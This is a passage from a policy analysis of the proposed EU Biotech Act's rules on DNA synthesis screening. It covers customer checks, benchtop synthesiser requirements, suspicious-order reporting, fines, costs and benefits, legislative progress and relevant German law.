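Article 54 allows the Commission, on the Advisory Group's advice, to issue guidance on which products Annex I covers, how to determine whether something is a sequence of concern, and how to assess legitimate need. The Commission could use that guidance to state that it expects providers to screen every order, and to describe an acceptable method. The articles on misuse do not name a screening standard, but the Commission could refer to an existing one in the guidance, such as ISO 20688-2, so that providers would not have to prove the quality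 of their system from scratch.

Guidance can explain a duty but cannot create one, and a court could disagree with the Commission's reading. The Commission "may" issue guidance but does not have to. *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on the European Biotech Act Proposal* (Roussanov, Vermosen and Gonzalez-Lamuno, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the act would apply without a transitional period except for some provisions on clinical trials. Providers could therefore face the duties before they have the guidance.

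The Commission could set technical details, such as a minimum length, in a delegated act, which would be binding. But that power extends only to Annex I, so the Commission could change which products are covered but could not require providers to check for them. The simplest solution is for Parliament and the Council to add a sentence to Article 44 requiring providers to check every nucleic acid order against Annex I before supply and to keep the result.

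### The call for licensed end users

Article 44 would make private companies responsible for deciding whether a customer can be trusted with a product of concern. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Biotech Act* (2026), an opinion adopted on 18 March by 208 votes to none, recommends giving the state more of this responsibility through a system like the one for drug precursors, in which authorities license the end users who may receive products of concern.

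The committee drafted an addition to Article 44 under which the EU would set up a licensing system within four years. Sellers would then check and report the customer's licence for each transaction and record the quantities. The committee argues that start-ups and small companies cannot easily find out what a customer in another country really does, and that they should not bear responsibility for their customers' conduct.

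A large synthesis company can employ people to verify foreign laboratories, but a firm with ten staff probably cannot. If authorities licensed customers, a group could change provider without being verified again. Authorities also have access to information that companies lack, and they could withdraw a licence after an incident.

But a licence would mostly show who the customer is, not whether a particular order makes sense for their work. A seller should still question an order for a human pathogen gene that comes unexpectedly from a licensed plant virus laboratory. The committee's text adds to Article 44 without deleting the existing checks, so sellers might have to do both, which would do little to reduce their work. It also does not specify to whom the seller should report the licence.

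Licensing could create considerable work for governments. In France, according to RAND, prefects license members of the public who want restricted chemicals under the explosives precursors rules, and sellers check their customers' identity and legitimacy. The committee's plan would require ordinary professional laboratories to hold licences as well. The system could take four years to set up, so sellers would need to use Article 44's own checks in the meantime. A sensible compromise might be to accept a licence as proof of identity and affiliation and leave the seller to judge the intended use.

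The Commission's text offers sellers optional guidance on how to assess legitimate need. This may make their decisions more consistent, but sellers would still make those decisions themselves.

### Identity checks and personal data

The customer file that Article 44 requires contains personal data, including proof of identity, a work history, publications and perhaps a note that another company once refused an order. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 3/2026* (10 March 2026) comments on this. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

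Most of the opinion concerns clinical trials. For customer checks, the authorities recommend guidance on which categories of personal data a seller may collect to verify a customer's identity, according to Roussanov and colleagues. The authorities base this on data minimisation, the EU data protection principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. They also want the legislators to clarify which factors make a transaction suspicious. The opinion is not binding, but Roussanov and colleagues expect it to influence the negotiations.

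The request on identity data is easy to justify. Article 44 requires "proof of identity" but does not say what counts as proof or whether the seller should keep a copy. One company might look at a passport and note that it had done so, another might store a scan of the passport for three years, and a third might accept a university email address. The email address is probably too little, and the scan may be more than the purpose requires. Article 54 does not list identity data among the topics that the Commission's guidance may cover, although a catch-all clause for other useful information would allow it.

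Article 46 of the proposal already partly meets the authorities' other request by describing several warning signs, such as unverifiable company details or delivery to a home address, but the authorities had seen this text when they asked for more clarity. Vague criteria can do harm. RAND draws a lesson from anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks must also judge their customers and report suspicions. It warns that badly designed thresholds and paperwork can miss high-risk cases while discouraging honest researchers, who may avoid projects that could get them rejected or tracked.

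## Synthesis machines, suspicious orders and penalties under the proposed EU Biotech Act

The customer checks in Article 44 rely on a seller, so they miss DNA that a laboratory makes on its own benchtop synthesiser. The Commission therefore wrote a separate rule for these machines in Article 45. Articles 46 to 54 cover suspicious orders, inspection, fines and expert advice.

### The rule for benchtop machines

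Article 45 requires any benchtop device made available in the EU to contain a mechanism that screens for the sequences of concern defined in Annex I. The device must not store the database of those sequences unencrypted or in a form that users could extract, presumably because a detailed list of dangerous sequences could help someone planning harm.

The punctuation of the storage rule leaves unclear whether manufacturers may keep the database on the machine if they encrypt it properly or must keep it off the machine altogether. The first reading is more likely, since a complete ban on local storage would leave no reason to mention encryption. Under the second, every machine would have to consult a remote server, and companies might object to sending out confidential designs. A Euronews (2023) opinion piece proposed encrypting orders before screening to protect privacy.

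The act defines benchtop equipment broadly, as anything that lets a user synthesise nucleic acids individually or in a core research facility (a shared laboratory that serves many groups). The definition has no minimum sequence length, so a machine that makes only very short strands would need a screening mechanism even if those strands were too short to meet any threshold in Annex I.

### What Article 45 leaves open

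Article 45 requires synthesis machines to screen sequences but not to block those they flag, so a machine that flagged a listed sequence and then made it would arguably comply. Recital 93 calls for an "automatic" mechanism, but a recital only helps to interpret the law, and an automatic check need not block anything. The new American purchasing conditions avoid this problem by allowing only authorised jobs to run.

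If the machine did stop, someone would have to be able to release legitimate jobs. Article 45 has no procedure for this. The legitimate need test in Article 43 would still apply, but the assessment in Article 44 covers only supply, so no one would be responsible for carrying out the test when a laboratory makes a gene for its own use. Legislators could give that responsibility to the institution's biosafety officer or to the company that runs the screening service.

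The most serious omission is probably that Article 45 does not require anyone to update a machine when the Commission later adds a virus to Annex I. The Euronews piece called for updating screening databases immediately when scientists identify a new potential pandemic pathogen.

Screening software needs updating even when the list stays the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that conventional screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazardous sequences, while AI-assisted design can produce sequences that look quite different but keep a hazardous function. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes a study led by Microsoft researchers in which AI-designed variants of known proteins of concern evaded screening. The researchers worked with four synthesis providers to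 improve their methods before publishing. A provider that screens centrally can apply such an improvement to its next order, but for a machine in a laboratory, someone has to send the improvement and someone has to install it.

The rule would not apply to machines already in laboratories as long as their owners kept them. A laboratory that sold or gave away an old synthesiser would be making it available, and would apparently have to ensure that it contained a screening mechanism. A university that wanted to donate an old machine might therefore find it easier to scrap it.

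It is also unclear who is responsible for a failure. Article 45 applies its requirement to the device and names no responsible person. The natural candidate is the supplier, which could be a distributor with no control over the software. If the mechanism worked on delivery and failed two years later, the supplier could argue that the device did "contain" one when it was made available. The buyer has no express duty to keep it working. Article 45 also sets no standard of accuracy, so an inspector would struggle to show that a poor mechanism was unlawful.

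Article 45 also does not require the seller to check who is buying the machine. Sellers must make that check only if Annex I lists the machine itself as a product of concern.

### Signs of a suspicious order

To identify the suspicious transactions that they must refuse and report, Article 46 asks sellers to consider all the circumstances, and in particular whether the customer:

- is unclear about their identity or affiliation, or gives details that the seller cannot verify
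- has no evident link to life science, or no plausible need for the product
- describes a use that does not fit their job or institution
- asks for unusual labelling or shipping, such as a new recipient's name after placing the order
- proposes unusual payment, such as cash for an expensive item, or offers more than the market price
- wants unusual secrecy about who they are, where the product will end up or what happens to the records
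- requests delivery to an address with no business or research justification, such as a home

None of these signs concerns the sequence. They describe the customer and the deal, so sales staff can spot them without training in biology.

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. The founder of a new company may pay with a personal card and have no office yet, and a firm preparing a patent application may want secrecy. Since sellers must weigh all the circumstances, one sign should not normally be enough to make a transaction suspicious. The EDPB and EDPS, which asked for clearer criteria, suggested that the definition of a suspicious transaction could refer to this list. That would help a little, but the list is open-ended, so a seller could still act on something that is not in it, and probably should be able to.

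Like sellers, online marketplaces must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and must refuse and report them. The seller using the marketplace remains responsible for the full customer check in Article 44. This division makes sense because a marketplace can see an odd payment or a changed delivery name but may know nothing about the customer's research. The act does not define "online marketplace", so the operator of a website that only forwards enquiries to laboratories may not know whether the site counts as one.

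### The report within 24 hours

A seller or marketplace must report a suspicious transaction, including an attempted one, within 24 hours of determining that it is suspicious. The act sets no time limit for making that determination, so a company could leave a doubtful order in a queue for weeks without breaching the 24-hour rule, although an inspector might then question whether its procedures were adequate.

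European providers would send the report to a national contact point, which must belong to, or have direct links with, law enforcement and the inspection authorities. The report should include, where possible, the customer's identity and the facts behind the suspicion.

Reports of suspicious cross-border orders go to the contact point in the member state "where the transaction was concluded or attempted". That is hard to apply to online sales, because if a researcher in Lyon orders from a company in Munich, the transaction could count as concluded in either country. With a 24-hour deadline, a simpler rule would work better, such as always reporting in the seller's country, provided that the contact point there then had to inform the other country.

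The act contains no such duty to pass reports on. Under Recital 94, reporting is meant to make other operators aware of a product's risks, but no article requires a contact point to warn them or to tell its counterparts abroad. The Commission could issue guidance on how authorities exchange information. The act also does not expressly protect a seller that reports a customer in good faith but turns out to be wrong, which could discourage a small company from reporting a valued client.

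To prevent double reporting, a separate paragraph exempts sellers that have already reported a transaction as suspicious under another EU law. It refers to the dual-use regulation and the rules on explosives precursors, and a seller unsure which law to follow should go by the product's intended use. A provider that suspects a foreign customer wants a listed viral gene for a weapon may have to notify its export licensing authority, and could then argue that it need not contact anyone else. This saves paperwork, but the police-linked contact point might never learn of the case unless the licensing authority shares it. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers such a case, because the export rules require a notification about the intended use and do not call it a report of a suspicious transaction.

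### What each member state must set up

Enforcing these duties would take national offices and staff. Articles 46 to 51 would require every member state to provide the following.

| What the state must provide | What the act requires | What it leaves to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | At least one, with a web form or other effective way to report | Its size and opening hours |
| Training | For police, first responders and customs officers, with adequate resources | Content and frequency |
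| Awareness-raising | Actions adapted to each sector, including on insider threats | How many people to reach |
| Inspection authority | Power to demand records, inspect sites and, where appropriate, make test purchases | Budget, staffing and choice of targets |
| Audits | Risk-based checks on economic operators | How often, and how to rank the risks |
| Penalties | Effective, proportionate and dissuasive | Types of penalty and actual amounts |

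Test purchases are the most useful of these powers. An inspector places an order under controlled conditions and sees whether the seller makes the required checks. This can reveal that a provider's software wrongly clears orders for listed items, which the provider's records would not show. Test purchases therefore partly make up for the lack of an express duty to screen sequences. The authority would need scientific staff to design the tests and secure ways to handle whatever a seller supplied.

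Audits must examine whether the operator has working checks on legitimate need, keeps proper records, and detects and responds to suspicious transactions and "incidents". The act does not define an incident or require anyone to report one. The audit articles do not cover benchtop screening mechanisms, but the inspection authority's general powers would, because they apply to the whole section on misuse. Universities that share listed genes have duties similar to a company's, but the audits cover only economic operators.

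National inspection authorities must also run regular simulation exercises. Police, inspectors, companies and research sectors must meet regularly to exchange information, and companies must brief their staff on the rules.

Many of these arrangements may not exist when the duties begin. Without a transitional period, the articles on misuse would apply from the twentieth day after publication. Unless it had prepared in advance, a member state would have less than three weeks to open a contact point, designate an inspection authority and put penalties in place. A provider might have to report an order within 24 hours to an office that did not yet exist. Manufacturers would have the same three weeks or less to change the machines they sell. Parliament and the Council could solve this by adding a transitional period, perhaps a longer one for machines than for contact points.

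### How large a fine could be

Member states may fine an economic operator up to 5% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. They must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when setting the amount.

A synthesis company with worldwide turnover of €40 million could be fined up to 5% of that, or €2 million. The fine is based on turnover, not profit, so if the company made €1 million in profit that year, it could be fined twice its profit.

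The act does not specify whose turnover counts when the company belongs to a group. If the same company were a subsidiary of a group with turnover of €1.2 billion, the limit would be €2 million based on its own turnover and €60 million based on the group's. For a large life science supplier, this difference could determine whether the fine is large enough to matter.

The 5% limit on fines applies to "economic operators", a term that Articles 46 and 47 use separately from online marketplaces. Member states must still have penalties for every breach, including breaches by marketplaces, but the act sets no limit or method for calculating a marketplace's fine. The same applies to any university that does not count as an economic operator.

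### Whether enforcement would be uneven

The 5% figure is a maximum, and the act has no minimum. One country could adopt the full 5% while another set a fixed maximum of €50,000. For the company with €40 million in turnover, the first limit would be 40 times the second. The second country would have to argue that its penalty was still dissuasive. If the Commission disagreed, it could take the country to court, but such cases are slow.

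National discretion over penalties has advantages. Countries differ in whether they punish businesses through administrative fines or criminal courts, and EU laws commonly leave this choice to them. A judge can also take better account of a small firm's circumstances than a uniform scale of penalties could.

Still, enforcement seems likely to be uneven, which would matter more in this market than in many others because providers can easily ship DNA across borders. RAND warns that uneven safeguards give customers a reason to move their orders to providers or jurisdictions with weaker safeguards. Common duties would remove some of these differences within the EU, but a company in a country that never inspects could still save money by checking less.

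The number of inspections may matter more than the size of the fines. A 1% chance of a €2 million fine has an expected cost of €20,000, which is less than the €25,000 expected cost of a 50% chance of a €50,000 fine. A country with modest fines and active inspectors could therefore deter carelessness better than one with fines at the full 5% and almost no staff.

The act does relatively little to make inspection more consistent across member states. The Commission "may" monitor national authorities by asking for records and running training exercises. A steering group of member states would help them coordinate enforcement and exchange information, including inspection findings. Legislators could go further by requiring each country to publish its number of audits, test purchases and fines. They could also set a minimum audit frequency for companies that sell listed products.

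### The Advisory Group and AI models used in biology

The Commission would appoint up to 25 independent experts in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI to the Advisory Group on Biosecurity. The group would advise on Annex I and on audits, and would monitor AI models used in biology, including specialised design tools and more general models trained on large collections of biological sequences.

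The group's work on AI matters for synthesis screening because a new model could change what the screening software has to recognise. If the experts found that a model could redesign a listed toxin so that it no longer resembled the original, they could advise the Commission to revise Annex I or its guidance. Annex I could in principle move towards describing dangerous functions instead of relying on known sequences, but providers would find such a list harder to apply.

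What the group does about a dangerous model depends on whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers it:

- If the AI Act does not cover the model, the group must send a "qualified alert" to the Commission and the member states when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a "biological systemic risk". The group can decide on an alert collectively, or at least half its members can start one, which means 13 in a group of 25. The alert must state the facts behind it and give a contact point for the developer.
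- If the AI Act does cover the model, the group informs that law's scientific panel, which may then alert the Commission's AI Office.

The act does not define biological systemic risk, so the experts would have to set their own threshold. After an alert, the Commission and member states "shall take appropriate measures" to control the risk. The clause that imposes this duty mistakenly refers to the paragraph about promoting dialogue between scientists and industry.

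More seriously, the alert gives nobody new powers over the developer. The act does not let the group demand access to a model or let the Commission order a company to restrict one. The Commission could propose new legislation, and member states could use any national powers they have. For models outside the AI Act, the system is therefore mainly an early warning.

### Guidance under Article 54

Besides customer checks, the Commission's optional guidance could cover how to recognise and report suspicious transactions, exchange information between countries and carry out audits. It could usefully explain which country's contact point should receive a cross-border report, or how many warning signs should normally lead to a refusal.

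Article 54's list of guidance topics includes "obligations" for people who are not economic operators and "requirements" for benchtop equipment, but guidance cannot impose either. The Commission could recommend that machines block flagged jobs and receive regular updates, and responsible manufacturers would probably follow the advice. A manufacturer that ignored it could argue that Article 45 requires neither measure. The Commission could not add these requirements by delegated act, which can change only Annex I. Parliament and the Council would have to write them into Article 45 or give the Commission a separate power to set technical rules for the machines.

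## The EU proposal's evidence, critics and progress to adoption

Parliament and the Council can still make such changes. By early December 2026, almost a year after the Commission proposed the regulation, neither appeared to have adopted a position on it. The agreements reported that year concern a companion directive, which covers genetically modified microbes and donor organs and contains no screening rules.

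### How screening came to sit in a competitiveness law

The act began as industrial policy. In its March 2024 communication *Building the future with nature*, the Commission stressed biotechnology's potential for growth and called for investment, infrastructure and more supportive rules. Later that year Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a biotech act to make it easier to bring products from laboratory to factory to market.

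Concern about misuse came from the EU's work on economic security. In a 2023 strategy, the European Commission named biotechnology as one of ten technology areas most likely to present immediate risks, and it began a joint risk assessment with the member states. That assessment found biosecurity risks that needed action, according to the Commission's staff working document of 26 May 2026, which sets out the analysis behind the act. In an October 2024 report on European preparedness, Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, recommended stronger defences against biological threats, including synthetic pathogens. According to the Commission, the European Parliament also recognised a need for biosecurity screening standards in a July 2025 resolution.

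The Commission brought the two concerns together by treating DNA synthesis as a technology that had developed faster than the law. The price of synthetic nucleic acids has fallen more than 100-fold in 20 years, and the EU has no common rules on screening them. Including screening in a larger act rather than a separate biosecurity law put it on the agenda early, but also tied it to disputes over medicines and clinical trials.

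The Commission's 2025 call for evidence drew 222 contributions, and its public consultation drew 359. In the call for evidence, several industry representatives supported common EU rules on screening. They complained that security practices vary widely between providers and that companies struggle to comply with different national rules.

In the public consultation, 77% of respondents considered biotechnology products on the single market safe and secure. The question covered biotechnology in general, so the result is weak evidence about synthetic DNA.

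### The legal basis and the choice of a regulation

The Commission's argument that differing national rules distort competition also matters legally. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission needs another legal basis to legislate on who may buy DNA. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws when differences between them obstruct the single market, and the competition argument fits that power.

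The argument is currently a little weak, because only a few member states have extended their domestic rules to genetic material. But the EU's Court of Justice has accepted harmonisation to prevent future obstacles to trade, provided that those obstacles are likely. Providers can also ship DNA across borders easily, so a strict rule in one country would soon affect competition with its neighbours.

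A directive would have let each member state write its own version of the screening rules, which could have recreated the differences that companies complained about. The companion law is a directive because it amends two older directives.

### What screening would cost

The Commission estimates that the rules would cover about 100 EU companies, roughly a fifth of the world's nucleic acid synthesis companies. It took the numbers from IBBIS, which counted 66 companies in the EU that make nucleic acids to order, four manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers and 40 third-party vendors. The rules would also bind companies outside the EU that sell custom nucleic acids into it, but the count excludes them. The EU market for custom synthesis is small, at roughly €500 million a year.

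The Commission's cost estimate assumes that 30% of these companies already screen customers, the midpoint of the 15% to 45% range in RAND's study. The 30% figure seems to be the best available estimate for European companies, and it is far below the 80% that people usually quote for the consortium's share of world capacity. The Commission now gives that share as "over 50%", citing the same 2017 protocol from which NTI took the 80% figure.

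| Annual cost | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|
| Synthesis companies | €10.5–22.2 million |
| Their customers | €16.4 million |
| Member states' enforcement | €14 million |
| EU-level enforcement | €1.3 million |
| **All direct costs** | **€42.2–53.9 million** |
| Research that people delay, abandon or do at higher cost | €97 million |
| Lost productivity in synthesis companies | €12.3–24.8 million |
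| **All costs, using the highest estimates** | **About €176 million** |

The Commission used two methods to estimate the range of costs for companies. For the lower figure, it assumed that each company without customer screening would hire one more person to work on biosecurity, and added the costs of software and adjusting to the new law. That comes to about €150,000 a year for each of roughly 70 companies. For the higher figure, €22.2 million, it adjusted RAND's estimate of the cost per order for EU wages and the custom part of the market. Even the higher figure is less than 5% of the market's annual value.

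Averages can hide the effect on very small companies. Providers with 40 to 50 staff told the Commission that screening takes half to all of one person's time, so a full-time post adds about 2% to their workforce. The same post would add 20% in a company of five. Such a company would have fewer orders to check and could use free software, but someone would still have to investigate customers who are hard to verify. Automation may help. Acelas and colleagues, whom the Commission cites, estimate that AI tools could cut the cost of verifying a customer from €1 to €0.20.

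The enforcement figure of €14 million a year looks low. It comes to about €520,000 for each of the 27 member states, and that sum would have to cover everything from the contact point to test purchases. The Commission explains that the cost is small because the act does not create a licensing system. That explanation would no longer apply if Parliament took up the European Economic and Social Committee's plan to license end users.

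Universities that send listed genes to other institutions also seem to be missing from the estimate. Article 44 would give them much the same duties as a company, but the Commission counted only synthesis companies as suppliers.

### Where the benefits come from

The Commission weighs these costs against an estimated benefit of €2.9 billion in 2027, rising to €5.5 billion in 2036. The figures come from RAND's model, which assumes that compulsory screening would lead companies to screen 98% of EU orders and that screening of orders outside the EU would rise by around 10%. On those assumptions, the risk of deliberate misuse falls by 35% and the risk of accidents by 86%. Screening probably reduces the risk of misuse less because someone intent on harm has more reason than a careless researcher to look for another source.

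The Commission concludes that the benefits are 16 times the costs, even with the highest cost estimates. That ratio depends heavily on how likely a pandemic is. The Commission lists a 1% chance each year of a large event, on the scale of Covid-19, that would cost the EU €19.6 trillion, and a 22% chance of a small event that would cost €72 million. Multiplying probability by cost gives an expected loss of €196 billion a year for the large event and €16 million for the small one. The 1% figure is expert judgement, because there is no record of past cases to check it against.

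These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the claimed benefit. If preventing 86% of accidents is worth €1.2 billion a year, all accidents together must cost about €1.4 billion. If preventing 35% of misuse is worth €1.8 billion, all misuse must cost about €5.1 billion. The total implied risk is therefore about €6.5 billion a year, around a thirtieth of the expected loss from large events alone.

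The Commission does not reconcile the two figures where it presents them. Perhaps only a small part of the listed risk involves ordered DNA, although the Commission labels all of it as risk from synthetic nucleic acids. The discrepancy makes the 16-to-1 ratio difficult to rely on, but it does not weaken the case for screening, since a larger risk would also mean a larger benefit.

A break-even calculation is more useful, because a sceptic who thinks the Commission's probabilities are much too high could still accept it. If a pandemic costs €19.6 trillion, spending €176 million a year on screening is worthwhile once it lowers the annual chance of a pandemic by about 1 in 111,000.

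There is also some direct evidence that voluntary screening lets dangerous orders through. The Commission recounts that in 2024 researchers at MIT ordered genetic fragments that together would be enough to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and that providers filled almost all of the orders.

A stronger objection is that RAND's analysis assumes mandatory screening of all synthetic nucleic acids longer than 50 base pairs bought or sold in the EU, while the Commission's text has no express duty to screen every order. If some providers read their duties narrowly, the share of orders screened could fall well below 98%, which would reduce the benefit. The €2.9 billion estimate therefore supports adding an express screening duty to Article 44 more than it supports adopting the article as it stands.

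To reach its €97 million estimate of research costs, RAND assumed that around 10% of researchers would respond to screening by making their DNA in-house, which costs them considerably more per order. If they did, the law would move synthesis from providers, which are subject to Article 44, to machines covered only by the much looser Article 45. The Commission counts this shift as an expense but does not appear to count it as a risk.

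### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal. The assessment compares several options, including doing nothing, and the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews a draft of it before the proposal is published. The Biotech Act came without a full assessment, so critics complain that the Commission settled the text before it supplied the evidence.

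In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it had done "all necessary preparatory work", including the call for evidence and the consultation. Its rules allow it to skip an impact assessment for urgent proposals if it publishes its evidence within three months. A file path left in a footnote of the staff working document mentions a "Derogation" and a document "in 3 months". The Commission took more than five months to publish the staff working document, and by then the European Economic and Social Committee and the data protection authorities had given their opinions.

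The Commission also revised its account of the problem in the meantime, though it says the changes do not alter the underlying rationale.

Publishing the analysis late addresses only part of the complaint, because the Commission compared its screening proposal only with the present situation and costed no alternatives. These could have included an express duty to screen every order, a licensing system for customers, or a purchasing condition like the American one. Legislators now have to settle these design questions, along with the minimum sequence length and whether benchtop machines must block flagged jobs. They have a good estimate of the overall value of screening, but almost no evidence about which version would work best.

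The complaint seems more damaging to other parts of the act. According to a guest article in EU Reporter, Nicolás González Casares, who drafted the environment committee's opinion, argues that a proposed 12-month extension of protection for certain biotechnology medicines lacks sufficient economic justification. The Commission's own estimates give that view some support. They put the extension's cost to patients and public payers at the equivalent of €615 million a year, more than three times the highest estimate for screening.

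### Industry, biosecurity groups and researchers

Like their American counterparts, European companies that already screen have good reason to want a mandate. At a Commission workshop in February 2026, a small European provider that checks all its orders and customers said the work was practical and efficient and did not affect delivery times. This is useful evidence that a small company can screen, but this provider chose to do so, and providers that do not screen have little reason to come forward and explain why.

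Industry support also carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Hopkins lists this among the challenges for American screening policy. In the EU, established providers could press for requirements that match their existing systems but would be expensive for newcomers to meet. The Commission could reduce this risk by stating in its guidance that providers may use any software that meets a published standard, including free tools.

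IBBIS has influenced the EU debate mainly by supplying information. The Commission used IBBIS's count of companies, map of national rules and free screening tool. The free tool helps to explain why estimated software costs are low, at €1.5 million for all companies together. Two IBBIS staff members, Alexanian and Millett, have argued for compulsory screening. Sentinel Bio's survey of screening tool providers gave results in line with the 30% assumption. So the groups that provided much of the evidence generally favour mandatory screening. This is unsurprising in such a small field, but it is another reason why an independent comparison of options would have helped.

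The Commission expects researchers, as customers, to spend €16.4 million a year on paperwork, changes to purchasing and compliance. It also accepts that some organisations might delay or drop projects because they fear slow or rejected orders. That fear would probably depend more on how quickly providers clear legitimate orders, which the act does not regulate, than on screening itself.

Scientists have campaigned more visibly against the companion directive. Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026), an article from a group that opposes looser rules on genetic modification, names the European Ecological Federation and the Federation of German Scientists among those calling for case-by-case assessment of modified microbes before their release. Their objections concern the effects of such organisms spreading in the environment and are unrelated to who may order DNA.

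### Two laws at different stages

The Commission proposed the regulation and the directive on the same day, and people often call both of them the Biotech Act. They have since progressed at different speeds.

| | Regulation | Companion directive |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure number | 2025/0406(COD) | 2025/0405(COD) |
| Main subjects | Health biotechnology, clinical trials, funding, misuse | Genetically modified microbes, processing of donor organs |
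| Synthesis screening | Yes | No |
| Council | Debate on 16 June 2026 | General approach on 16 June 2026 |
| Parliament | Draft report and amendments | Position adopted in November 2026 |
| Next step | Each institution agrees its position | First three-way negotiation on 7 December 2026 |

At their June meeting, health ministers agreed a general approach on the directive, as Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported the next day. They held only a policy debate on the regulation, which is an exchange of views that does not commit anyone to a text.

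For that debate, the presidency, which chairs the Council's meetings, prepared a background note, the Council of the EU's *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026). In it, the presidency supported a harmonised EU framework to control access to sensitive biotechnologies, and listed biosecurity last among the act's six main elements. It asked ministers two questions, one about their national priorities and one about how the act could improve competitiveness and access to new products, neither of which required them to discuss screening.

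Press coverage of the debate concentrated on medicines, as the title of Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) suggests. The Council has no agreed position on the screening rules in Articles 43 to 55. No dispute over them has been reported, which might mean that governments broadly accept the rules or have not yet looked at them closely.

Parliament has an equal say with the Council under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, according to Parliament's summary of the file. Parliament voted on the directive in November 2026. The position Save Our Seeds describes is entirely about modified microbes. Members kept environmental monitoring after authorisation, required a review after ten years and let member states ban microbes that the EU had authorised. Marta Temido, a Portuguese Socialist, led that work. The regulation has different rapporteurs,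 the members who draft Parliament's position, and there is no sign that a committee or the full Parliament has voted on it.

The rapporteurs, Vytenis Andriukaitis (a former EU health commissioner) and Wouter Beke, wrote a joint draft report for the committees on industry and public health. Other members then tabled many amendments. One batch alone, the Publications Office of the EU's *AMENDMENTS*, covers numbers 603 to 857. The amendments don't change the proposal until the committees vote, and the committees can reject or merge them. Articles 43 to 55 therefore still stand as the Commission wrote them.

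The rapporteurs favour a broader act, which could affect screening indirectly by weakening any claim that the screening rules cover only health biotechnology. The European Bioeconomy Alliance, a group of industry associations, welcomed the draft report in its letter *Biotech Act I* for extending its ambition beyond health to all biomanufacturing, including food, chemicals and fuels.

### When the rules could start to apply

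The regulation has no fixed adoption date. The European Parliament and the Council must first settle their positions on it. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and each must formally approve the result before the EU can publish it.

The Council agreed its general approach to the directive in June 2026, but negotiators will not meet for the first time until 7 December, nearly six months later. The regulation is longer, covers more subjects and does not yet have a general approach, so its adoption seems unlikely before the second half of 2027. A dispute over medicine prices could delay it further. The €2.9 billion in benefits that the Commission estimated for 2027 therefore look unattainable, even if its model is sound.

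The Commission's text includes no transitional period for the screening rules, but Parliament and the Council may well add one. If they do, the duties might not apply to any provider until 2028 or later.

Legislators could in theory pass the misuse rules faster by separating them from the rest of the regulation, since no one seems to oppose them outright. But that would require a new proposal or an agreement to split the current one, and the rules would no longer be part of a law that governments want for other reasons.

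### The second Biotech Act

The Commission considered a single act for all biotechnology, then split it in two. It planned to propose the second act in 2026, focused on industrial biotechnology, biomanufacturing and measures that help the whole sector. The announced scope does not include synthesis screening.

In the Council of the EU's *An integral EU Biotech Act II for a competitive Europe* (2026), a paper for a ministers' meeting on 26 February, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Portugal asked for simpler rules on genetic modification, more finance for growing companies and a central contact point for innovators. Their paragraph on national security concerns economic and knowledge security in general and does not mention synthetic DNA. In it, they also asked that governments use security measures proportionately and only against clearly defined risks.

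A government that wants an express duty to screen sequences, or firmer rules for benchtop machines, would therefore do better to seek them in the proposed regulation, while its text can still be changed, than to leave them for the second act.

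## Germany and other EU member states

Until an EU regulation applies, national law decides whether a provider must check an order from a customer in its own country. In its explanatory memorandum to the Biotech Act, published in German as *Europäische Biotech-Verordnung* (Europäische Kommission, 2025), the Commission justifies EU action by arguing that "divergent or absent" national screening rules raise compliance costs, make competition unequal and weaken prevention.

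"Absent" is accurate, since RAND found that the law does not require screening across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and that no binding rule requires researchers to buy from providers that screen. National laws differ, but "divergent" is harder to defend because they mostly govern who may hold, work with or export dangerous biological material, and only some cover DNA made to order.

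### What German law asks of providers and customers

Germany has no single biosecurity statute. Its rules are spread across laws on infection, workplace safety, genetic engineering, trade and weapons, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, wrote the report after the defence committee pressed for a study. TAB found no explicit legal duty for synthesis providers to screen sequences or customers.

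Of Germany's laws, the Infection Protection Act comes closest to regulating the supply of synthetic DNA. Anyone who works with human pathogens or gives them to someone else needs a permit, and those who work with them must also notify the authorities. The authorities consider the applicant's expertise and reliability. But the act covers pathogens, and a single viral gene cannot infect anyone, so a provider probably doesn't need a permit to ship one. Separate laws cover animal and plant diseases.

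The Biological Agents Ordinance, which protects workers, covers microorganisms, cell cultures and certain parasites, but not synthetic DNA by itself. Employers must document the agents they use and restrict access to the more dangerous ones.

The Genetic Engineering Act mainly binds the customer. It sorts genetic engineering work into four safety levels and confines it to designated facilities. Laboratories must notify or register work at the two lower levels. For the two higher levels, they need a permit and must keep fuller records, and the authority considers whether the applicant is reliable. These duties begin when someone puts the ordered DNA into an organism, after the provider has shipped it. A provider that grows its products in bacteria before delivery would presumably need a designated facility too, but its duties would concern safe handling, not its customers' identity.

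Germany enforces the EU's export controls through its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which sets criminal penalties for exporting without a required licence. Exporters apply for licences from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. An ordinance under the act also bans transfers of certain dual-use goods, including some biological agents, to countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia. Export control law is the only biosecurity law that currently applies to benchtop synthesisers. The EU control list covers automated machines that can make strands longer than 1,500 nucleotides in a single run with an error rate below 5%.

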